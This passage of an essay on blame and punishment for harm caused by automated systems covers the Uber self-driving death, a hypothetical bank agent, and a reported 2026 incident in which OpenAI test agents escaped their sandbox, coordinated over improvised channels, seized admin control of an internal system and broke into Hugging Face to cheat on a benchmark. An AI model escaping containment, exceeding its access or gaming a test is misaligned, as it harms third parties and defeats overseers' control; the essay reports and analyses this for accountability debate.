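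### The prosecution

The first headlines were about an Uber car killing a pedestrian. Within days, television stations were showing video of Vasquez, the driver, looking into her lap, and coverage turned to her. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County, also in Arizona. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She sent the case back for further review and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB published its full findings about Uber's safety practices.

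By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could become a misdemeanour. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

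### Scapegoating or deserved blame

Marc Green, who writes on human factors, argues in *Death By Uber 1* that Vasquez was a scapegoat. He accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself, because its investigators wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation and that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of such work, then named one distracted human as the probable cause. A Google experiment is further evidence that the job was unreasonable. In 2013, the company had employees supervise self-driving cars on their commutes, but it ended the experiment within weeks because they typed on their phones and even fell asleep.

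The case against Vasquez is still fairly strong. She had weeks of training and worked under a rule against phones. Automation may explain why an operator's mind wanders, but it is a weaker excuse for having a television show on from the start of the trip. Earlier that night she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which the NTSB called a clear example of deliberate distraction. A predictable lapse can still be someone's fault, as drunk driving is. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had grown complacent too, because it dropped the second operator when testing was going well. If complacency excuses the driver, it would seem to excuse her managers as well.

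Scapegoating means blaming someone beyond their fault. An operator who did something wrong can therefore still be a scapegoat, and the company's wrongdoing isn't enough to show that she was one. A better test is to compare her share of the blame with her share of the control, the information and the time to act. This is close to Elish's approach, since University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* describes her as mapping whether control and responsibility are proportionate. The comparison has to include people who could have prevented the harm months earlier, or whoever was there at the end will always seem most responsible.

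The operators at Three Mile Island had control of the pumps and hours to act, but their instruments misled them, so blaming them for most of the accident was scapegoating. The Air France pilots are harder to judge, because they had a stall warning and a few minutes to act, but little practice and confusing feedback. Vasquez deserves more blame than either group. She had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and although she had only seconds to react to Herzberg, she could have put the phone away at any point during the 39 minutes she spent on public roads.

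Uber had more control, knowledge and time to act than Vasquez did. It decided how the car would brake, knew that operators were using their phones, and had five months to reverse its decision about the second operator. If the NTSB's account of her phone use is right, Vasquez deserved her conviction for endangerment, and the unfairness is that she was the only defendant. Her case therefore supports Danaher's prediction of scapegoating less than it first appears to.

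The shares of blame in this test can't be exact percentages. Either an alert driver or the Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg, so blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming Vasquez less.

Whether the operator in the bank case deserves blame depends on what the screen showed and how the operator responded. If the screen showed every agent working normally while one emptied accounts, the operator would be in much the same position as the Therac-25 technician. If it displayed a warning for ten minutes while the operator watched a film, the operator's position would be closer to Vasquez's. Either way, a prosecutor should also ask who decided that one person could supervise dozens of agents.

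## The argument that the company is a proper target

Somebody decided how many agents the operator in the bank case had to watch, and somebody at Uber decided to send Vasquez out alone. On one view, decisions like these mean that there is usually no retribution gap. An AI system may do things nobody planned, but managers choose how to train it, which safeguards to leave on, how closely to watch it and whether to continue after a warning. If they could foresee the kind of harm that followed, the company is a proper target of blame, and there is no need to blame the AI system or the person supervising it instead.

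The most revealing case so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how good several of its models were at breaking into software. To find the most they could do, it left off many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. It ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, shared what they learned through channels OpenAI had not given them, and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity.

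The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The break-in did not improve their scores, because most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grading would have accepted.

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to the allegations in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

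Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It stopped the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). By the time OpenAI noticed, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its own agents. Fortune (2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's later technical report that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

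OpenAI had earlier warnings, though. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, an article in Tech Policy Press, pieced together a 64-day sequence from the company's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent reach the internet and use a message board | Let the work continue |
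| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | A further alert led staff to the agents' activity | Connected it to Hugging Face |
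| July 23–29 | One copy of a model was still running on July 29 | Shut the research models down in stages |

### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholder defendants. The state still has to prove the complaint's allegations.

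Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. He says that OpenAI deliberately removed the models' protections during testing. He also says that it told the public it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but used a flawed environment and monitored it poorly. In the weeks before the attack, he says, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

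Like Abungu's argument about the agent that turns on the stove, this argument depends on the category of harm being foreseeable. It doesn't require anyone to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

State attorneys general had already made a narrower criticism in a joint letter of August 4, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed, saying that OpenAI failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got past it by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defence of what OpenAI believed in early May, but a much weaker one of its decision to resume on July 7. By then one team had seen an agent reach the internet and another had dealt with agents taking over an internal system, so even if OpenAI could hope that it had fixed every flaw, it had good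 evidence that the agents would look for more.

An alert looks more serious after a disaster than before it. Without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, it is hard to judge how unreasonable it was to dismiss the one in June. OpenAI says only that some early signals should have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight".

The company's later experiments help the state's case more. OpenAI found that running the test with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that system during the investigation, so the July version might have done less well. But the company already monitored most of its internal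 coding agents this way and had not extended the monitoring to these tests. This resembles Uber's decision to switch off the working emergency brakes in its car.

The suit has two legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises deceived people. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. An attack on one company doesn't obviously fit that description, so the state emphasises the danger to everyone else, including "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua.

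Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Only the penalties are plainly punitive, and their size depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, they would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted every customer who read a misleading promise, they could owe far more. Because the case is civil, nobody would go to prison.

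OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed findings, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Attorney General Bonta (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

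Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a poor answer to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, since a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. It is a better argument about fairness, because retributivists generally want similar wrongs to receive similar punishments, and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems too. But that is a reason to examine Anthropic as well, and it doesn't make OpenAI's decisions any better.

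### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Early news coverage focused on the AI agent. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok" during a security test. OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its July statement, but in August it called the agents' behaviour "misaligned" and warned of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such language makes the AI sound needlessly human and draws criticism away from OpenAI. He pointed out that people chose to turn the safeguards off.

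Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that investigators should begin with what managers decided and treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. In their view, an investigation that starts by asking why the model misbehaved soon becomes a puzzle about how a complicated machine works. The company can then present the harm as new and unpredictable, which is what it would want to argue in court.

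For example, one outside review could not settle whether OpenAI should have resumed the tests, however well it explained the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only July 7 to 13. That period began on the day the tests resumed, so their 91-page analysis left out the warnings of May, June and July 5. The reviewers acknowledged that they had not covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of the company's own investigation.

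Other commentators worry more that people are playing down what the agents did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an operation on its own. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications.

These positions are compatible. A zookeeper who leaves a gate open is responsible for what the tiger does next, even though the tiger walked out by itself. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues therefore claim more than their argument needs when they describe model outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the others were hacking and declined to join in, and no manager decided which agents would decline.

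Misalignment isn't much of an excuse, because it can be traced to the company's own training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The word "rogue" hasn't prevented investigations either. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. But the word may still influence what investigators look for, which is the more specific danger that Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues describe.

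### Command responsibility

The Hugging Face incident gives unusually strong support to the view that there is no gap. OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks, ran them and was supposed to be watching them. In the bank case, different parties have those responsibilities, and each can blame the others. The July attack also came after weeks of warnings. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face on the first day they reached the internet, the case against OpenAI's managers would be much weaker.

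For such harder cases, Danaher considers a proposal from Hellström, the computer scientist who coined the term "autonomous power". Army commanders take responsibility for the misdeeds of troops carrying out their orders. Hellström suggests treating the creation and release of an autonomous robot the same way, so that a large company's senior managers would answer for whatever its robots do.

This would be a new standard of responsibility, whereas Bonta is applying existing law to a new kind of harm. Lawmakers would announce the standard in advance to everyone in the business. Managers would then have a reason to be careful about what they release and to build in safeguards such as a kill switch. They would also be fairer targets if something went wrong, because they would have taken the job knowing the rule.

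Danaher accepts that command responsibility might close the gap, but he has three worries, the most serious of which is about justice. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was tried and executed for war crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are more lenient. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, for example, requires that a civilian superior either knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. But under a lenient rule, there may again be nobody to punish.

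OpenAI's account partly resembles Yamashita's defence. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. The comparison is limited because Yamashita was commanding an army in wartime, while OpenAI's managers had designed their own reporting lines and could have checked whether bad news was getting through. A strict rule would still be unjust in some cases, since it would treat a manager with an excellent warning system like one who had none. Under a rule like the treaty's, the outcome would depend on what particular managers had read or heard by July 7.

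Danaher also fears that harsh rules would discourage useful technology, such as self-driving cars that could reduce road deaths. The 2026 case gives this worry less support than one might expect. OpenAI paused some of its training before any court ordered it to, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company also already used most of the missing safeguards elsewhere, so a rule requiring them would have been a fairly small burden.

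But the agents were taking a test that exists partly for safety, and the threat of prison could discourage such tests. A rule that punished managers for testing without proper containment and monitoring would be easier to defend than one that punished them for every escape.

Finally, command responsibility requires someone to be in command. Danaher points out that people scattered across several countries can now develop AI together with no clear hierarchy. OpenAI can still be held to the doctrine because it has executives, a safety and security committee and staff who can stop a test. The doctrine will be harder to apply if open-source models soon reach comparable capabilities, as OpenAI predicts, because the people who run those models may not belong to any organisation.

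Even a company with a clear hierarchy can be vague about who decides what. After the incident, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules would make the next incident easier to investigate, as would a requirement to name a responsible person in advance.

### Company or executive

Bonta's complaint names no executive. In a separate suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. It is unclear which target people would find more satisfying.

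Danaher argues that punishing a company isn't enough, citing the public demand after 2008 for individual bankers to suffer too. He cites no survey, and the demand shows only that many people wanted more than corporate fines. The fines may still have given them some satisfaction. The bereaved families were divided over the convictions of Air France and Airbus. Another drawback of fines, for a retributivist, is that shareholders bear much of the cost even if they had no say in the decision.

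Hugging Face, the most direct victim in 2026, made different demands. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. But his requests are a poor guide to what a grieving relative would want, because he runs a technology company that was working with OpenAI on the investigation, and nobody in his family had died.

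There is also a philosophical reason to punish the company itself. Suppose one team knew in May that agents could reach the internet, another knew in July that the agents had taken over an internal system, and a manager who knew only part of this approved the restart. Each might deserve only mild blame, like the 300 engineers who worked on the bank agent. Yet the company had all the information and the power to combine it. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court allowed jurors to add up what different employees knew. But scattered knowledge doesn't amount to a guilty mind if nobody made the decision knowing all the facts. Such knowledge seems a better basis for condemning how a company organises itself than for treating the company as though it had knowingly attacked someone.

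A retributivist needs intent, recklessness or gross negligence to punish an individual. Intent looks very unlikely here. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes Delangue as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent on their part". Cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence of hacking requires that someone "knowingly hack a website", and that OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

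Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Gross negligence means falling far below ordinary care, even if the person didn't notice the risk. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both, as well as ordinary carelessness. A manager who ignored a warning may have been reckless, but one who missed it was at most grossly negligent.

The staff who let the test continue in June might have understood that the agents could reach outside systems, or might have thought the message board was a harmless oddity. The people who resumed the tests on July 7 more plausibly deserve serious blame, because they knew that agents had just gained control of an internal system. Their partial fixes count in their favour, since they tried to reduce the danger, but also make it harder for them to claim they were unaware of it. Whether they were reckless depends on what they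 thought the fixes had achieved, and internal messages from those two days would be better evidence of that than anything the agents wrote.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes. If those warnings reached the people who approved the restart, and concerned the same dangers, the case for recklessness would be considerably stronger. If the researchers spoke up only afterwards, the dismissals might reflect badly on OpenAI, but they would be little evidence of what anyone knew on July 7.

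## Punishing the AI system or restraining the wish to punish

Suppose investigators review the record of the bank case and find that nobody was reckless or grossly negligent. The developer tested the agent properly, the deployer monitored it closely, and the user meant no harm, but the account holders are still angry. Among writers who accept that such cases can happen, some would punish the agent itself, while others would ask the account holders and everyone else not to act on their anger.

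### Why a substitute may not satisfy

Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, imagines a driver who hits a pedestrian and walks away. A charity pays the pedestrian at least as much as a court would have awarded, and the driver never thinks about the accident again. Mulligan expects the pedestrian to feel "a nagging frustration" because he or she lacks satisfaction, by which she means the restoration of the victim's standing relative to the wrongdoer. Revenge can provide satisfaction, but so can an apology or a court's finding. One of her examples is the symbolic dollar that the singer Taylor Swift won in a groping case.

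Mulligan then imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. The law can still make the manufacturer pay, but Mulligan thinks it is most sensible to say that the robot caused the damage. She considers being angry at it as rational as being angry at a dog for biting the mailman. This is why she thinks victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by a substitute.

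Mulligan sees no reason not to punish a robot if doing so would help the victim, whether or not the robot is guilty. If free will only means acting on one's own intentions without outside force, a robot has about as much of it as a person. If a robot is more like a rock, it neither deserves punishment nor deserves to be spared.

Mulligan's own evidence does not fit this conclusion well. She cites a 2011 study in which revenge satisfied people when the offender recognised why he was suffering. A robot may be unable to show this recognition in a way people appreciate, so she wants a court or another authority to approve the punishment publicly. But the public acknowledgement may then be what satisfies the victim, and a court can provide that without anyone smashing a robot. Experiments have begun to test whether punishing a machine satisfies people at all.

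The gardening robot also differs from the bank agent in that it is a single machine with its own history. Mulligan accepts that when many similar devices make the same error, people may reasonably blame the developer or manufacturer, even if nobody can explain the error. Companies usually run many copies of one AI model, so her argument is weaker for agents like the ones that caused trouble in 2026.

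### Extending criminal law from companies to machines

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) proposed three models of liability. Under "perpetration via another", the person who used the AI system is guilty and the system is an innocent instrument, like a child an adult sends to deliver drugs. The "natural-probable-consequence" model covers programmers and users who were negligent, or whose system committed a different crime from the one they planned. Under "direct liability", the system itself is guilty. Only direct liability would help when no human is at fault.

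Criminal offences generally require both an act and a particular state of mind. Hallevy argues that if an AI system meets both requirements, nothing should prevent a court from convicting it. Courts already convict corporations, and he finds "no substantive legal difference" between corporations and AI systems.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, find a difference between companies and AI systems. When a court convicts a company, it usually attributes to the company the state of mind of an employee who was acting on its behalf. When an AI system causes harm through nobody's fault, there is no person whose intent the court could attribute to the system. If a developer did intend the harm, a prosecutor can charge the developer. The method that works for companies is therefore least useful in the cases that create a retribution gap.

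Abbott and Sarch suggest two other ways to convict an AI system. Courts could define mental states by behaviour, so that a system intends a result if it adjusts its conduct to make that result more likely. By that standard, the bank agent intended to empty the accounts. Legislators could instead create strict liability offences that only AI systems can commit. Strict liability is unjust to people because it condemns the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch assume that today's software has no feelings or interests and so cannot suffer that injustice. However, a conviction without fault would no longer condemn anyone for a culpable act, and that condemnation was supposed to help the victims.

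### Machine guilt

Philosophers also object that a machine cannot deserve punishment if it cannot suffer. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley answers with Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Cogley has in mind future weapons that could recognise a surrender and understand criticism, but could not feel pain.

Cogley argues that designers would have to give such a weapon "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that the weapon did wrong and how seriously, and then makes it revise its view of what it may do. This state need not be painful or conscious. The weapon would need it because nobody can write a rule for every situation on a battlefield, so it will make mistakes and must learn from them, partly from people's blame, as soldiers do. He thinks a weapon that can acknowledge a wrong and change in response would deserve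 blame within its area of work.

Cogley concedes that treatment which doesn't harm its target is not strictly punishment, so he uses "punishment*" to mean destroying or disabling a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He thinks punishment* could deter, condemn, teach and restore trust to the extent that ordinary punishment does, with fewer moral drawbacks because nobody suffers. If people would miss only the enjoyment of seeing a wrongdoer hurt, he considers that no loss. He concludes that anyone who still thinks it unreasonable to punish* a robot should carefully consider whether it is reasonable to punish people.

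This dismisses retributivism too quickly. Someone can believe that a murderer deserves hardship without enjoying the murderer's pain. Cogley shows at most that a robot could deserve blame. He also admits that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. Punishment* would then teach the robot nothing, so the case for it would rest on its effects on people.

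### What a sentence would consist of

Proposed punishments for AI systems mostly adapt sentences given to humans or medieval practices. Ungless and colleagues describe Hallevy's proposal, which replaces the death penalty with deletion and community service with work for the public good. Mulligan suggests taking the robot away from its owner, erasing some or all of its memory, or having someone examine its code and add to it. She prefers "noxal surrender", an early medieval practice in which the victim or the victim's family was given the animal or object that had caused serious damage or death. The new owner could use the robot, or take it to an empty field and hit it with a baseball bat.

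None of this applies easily to the bank agent. The model behind it is essentially a file of numbers, which a company can copy exactly and run many times at once. If a court deleted the copy that emptied the accounts, the deployer could immediately start an identical one. Deleting every copy would be a real loss, mainly to the developer and its other customers, and would be impossible if the developer had published the file for anyone to download. Noxal surrender would give the account holders a copy of the model while the developer kept the original.

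Retraining is the most promising punishment, because it could make the agent less likely to steal again. But a responsible developer would retrain the agent anyway, without a trial, and the public might see this as a repair rather than a punishment. Retraining also complicates the verdict, since the retrained model is not quite the same one that emptied the accounts. Ungless and colleagues ask what would count as "the accused" when a system is distributed or exists in several versions.

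A sentence harsh enough to matter would therefore fall mostly on the owner. Abbott and Sarch see this as partly a benefit, because the risk of losing a valuable system would encourage developers, owners and users to be careful. But in the cases at issue, those people have done nothing that deserves punishment. Making them pay for the harm through civil liability would encourage the same care without the pretence that a machine is being punished.

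### The case against convicting machines

Abbott and Sarch test the idea of punishing AI on what they call "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no human is identifiably culpable. In one example, a university uses an AI program to buy class materials for new students. After learning from online discussions of engineering projects, the program orders radioactive material, and students die. Its programmers and the university had taken reasonable care.

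Convicting the program might deter careless development elsewhere. It might also reassure the families that the state takes their loss seriously and prevent the loss of trust in the law that Danaher fears.

Against this, Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing a machine to placate people who want retaliation would be close to mob justice, because a demand can be popular without being just. A conviction could also strengthen the belief that AI systems are like people and lead users to trust them too much. Legislators would have to make the program a legal person and rewrite basic rules, such as the requirement that a crime include a voluntary act. Legal personhood might also bring rights, which can grow over time. American corporations began with a limited set, and the Supreme Court has since expanded their freedom to spend money on political speech and recognised a company's claim to religious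 belief.

They conclude that punishing AI could be coherent but is not justified, because modest changes to the criminal law for people and wider civil liability would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. One such change would make a designated person responsible for each system. They also note that, as of 2019, there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crimes. The incidents of 2026 weaken that point less than their number suggests. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, followed weeks of warnings to OpenAI's staff, so it is far from clear that no human was culpable.

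Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more practical objection in 2017. As Ungless and colleagues summarise it, companies could assign responsibility to an AI system whose punishment achieves nothing. Suppose the deployer in the bank case had made its agent a legal person with no assets. A court could convict the agent and order its deletion, and the deployer could carry on with a new one. Bryson and her co-authors warn that the usual ways of holding someone to account, "from apology to jail time", may be unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective against a machine. Danaher worried that companies would build machines to attract blame, and a conviction like this would help them do so.

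Supporters of punishing AI can reply that a court could convict both the machine and the company. Cogley says that programmers and commanders who act wrongly should answer for it too. But this works only if prosecutors keep investigating after an easy conviction and the public continues to care. Since the benefit to victims is uncertain and the opportunity for companies to shift blame is obvious, the case against convicting machines is stronger for now. It would need to be reconsidered if AI systems turned out to have experiences and interests of their own, though punishing them could then also be cruel.

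### The argument that anger is poor evidence

If neither a human nor a machine is a suitable target, people could instead learn not to act on the wish to punish. The main argument for this comes from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's *The Evolution of Retribution* (2017), which a critic of Danaher later applied to harm by robots. It is a debunking argument, meaning that it tries to undermine a belief by explaining where the belief came from:

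1. After a wrong, people feel that punishment is right, whatever good it does. They treat this feeling as evidence that it is right.
2. Anger produces the feeling. An angry person finds hitting back worthwhile in itself, without first working out what it will achieve.
3. Anger evolved because of what it achieved, such as discouraging others from doing harm.
4. People would therefore have the feeling even if punishment had no value apart from its effects.
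5. So the feeling is poor evidence that punishment has any such value.

The desire for retribution is like a broken fuel gauge that always points to empty. The tank may well be empty, but the gauge gives the driver no reason to think so. Likewise, the argument shows only that the feeling cannot justify retribution, which may still be justified on some other ground.

The critic then argues that when a robot causes harm and nobody is truly to blame, acting on the feeling is likely to mean punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. He thinks people therefore ought not to act on it and are morally responsible for controlling it.

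To explain how, he turns to research on implicit bias, the automatic associations that lead people to discriminate even when this goes against their principles. People can't just decide to stop having these associations, but the philosophers Jules Holroyd and Daniel Kelly argue that they can control them indirectly, by changing their surroundings or training their habits. For example, someone can rehearse the thought "If I see a Black face, I will think 'safe'" until it comes automatically. The critic suggests a similar plan for harm caused by robots. A person who learns that a robot has caused harm and that no one is to blame would think that retribution is not the right response.

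An important weakness of the comparison is that people with an implicit bias often want to be rid of it, whereas angry victims usually think their anger is justified. The account holders in the bank case therefore have little reason to rehearse a plan for giving up their anger.

The plan also requires people to know that nobody is to blame, which is often unclear for months. After the attack on Hugging Face, someone who had learned to let go of anger at the first sign of a rogue machine might have stopped asking about OpenAI's managers too soon. That habit would benefit a company at fault, much as blaming the machine would. The advice is safer for judges and officials who have already seen an investigation's findings.

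### Whether the argument proves too much

The five steps don't mention machines. If the origins of anger discredit the wish to punish someone for a robot's harm, they equally discredit the wish to punish a murderer because he deserves it. Danaher's critic accepts this and says the problem extends to every case where people try to use these feelings to justify punishment.

That position is consistent, but it makes the debunking argument mostly unnecessary in the cases it was meant for, because a retributivist already agrees that nobody should be punished for a harm that was nobody's fault. The argument matters more when somebody is at fault, such as a manager who ignored a warning. It would remove one reason for punishing the manager, and the case for punishment would then have to rest on deterrence or on a better defence of retribution.

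This argument may also threaten beliefs the critic wants to keep. Most people feel that it is wrong to punish an innocent operator, even if it would make other operators more alert. Evolution may have produced that feeling because of its effects too, perhaps because groups that punished at random fell apart. If so, the feeling is no better as evidence than anger is. The critic could answer that scapegoating has bad consequences, which is usually true. But the objection to scapegoating would then depend on those consequences, and it would be hard to rule out a case where it did more good than harm. To avoid this, the critic would need to explain why the feeling against punishing the innocent is more trustworthy than anger at the guilty.

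Cogley supports punishing robots and Danaher's critic opposes acting on the wish for retribution, but both end up questioning how people punish one another. Anyone trying to settle whether to punish AI will therefore probably have to address human punishment too.

### Whether the wish can change

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who applies Thomas Hobbes's political theory to machines, holds that a conflict between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves matters only if it destabilises institutions. It would be a serious problem if the account holders stopped trusting the courts, even if their anger were unreasonable, but not if they grumbled and accepted their refunds. A retributivist would object that jailing a blameless operator is wrong even if it keeps everyone calm. Still, Sætra's view makes much of the dispute a factual one about how people behave when nobody is punished and whether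 their expectations can change.

Robinson and Kurzban think such intuitions are fairly fixed. They asked people to rank short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and found very wide agreement about core wrongs such as theft and physical attack. They think evolution is the most likely explanation. The legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman reply that people disagree deeply about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are, and that simple descriptions hide this disagreement by leaving out the details to which different cultures attach different meanings.

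Both sides may be right about different parts of the bank case. Nearly everyone will agree that emptying strangers' accounts is wrong. They are much less likely to agree on whether the wrongdoer is the agent, the user, the deployer or nobody, because people have had little time to form a settled view of AI agents.

Robinson and Kurzban's position also creates a problem for restraint. The debunking argument works only if the wish to punish evolved, but the more firmly evolution has fixed that wish, the harder people will find it to control.

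Some historical evidence supports the cultural side. Mulligan notes that European courts tried animals from around the ninth century to the nineteenth, usually for killing people. Authorities still put down dangerous dogs, but they do it to protect the public, and hardly anyone expects a trial first. Individual victims may be unable to choose what will satisfy them, as Mulligan says, but societies have changed their minds over several generations about what it makes sense to punish.

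## Do people want AI systems punished, and does it satisfy them?

Many people say they want AI systems punished. The main evidence is *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, a 2021 paper by Gabriel Lima and three colleagues, who surveyed 3,315 US residents online. Each participant read a short case from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human committed a legal offence. In some versions the agent had a human supervisor, and in others it was autonomous. The researchers then repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244 people, whose answers supported the main findings.

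### How much punishment people want, and what for

Participants rated the agent on scales from 0 to 3. The averages were:

| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People gave AI programs and robots nearly the same ratings, so having a body made little difference. Whether the agent was a human or a machine accounted for about 16% of the variation in how much punishment people wanted, while whether it had a supervisor accounted for about 1%. People wanted slightly more punishment for autonomous agents than for supervised ones.

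Participants were sharply divided over punishing the machine, although their average answer of 1.42 looks like a mild wish to punish. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was 1.28. If everyone chose a whole number from 0 to 3, a spread that wide means that about 70% chose either 0 or 3. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% wanted no punishment for the machine and at least 25% wanted the maximum.

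Lima and colleagues also asked what punishing a machine would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants wanted machines punished, but they doubted that punishment would work as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75). They did think the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), the legal changes that would make punishment possible. A court can't fine something that owns nothing, and the researchers argue that criminal punishment is hard to imagine for something with no independence to lose.

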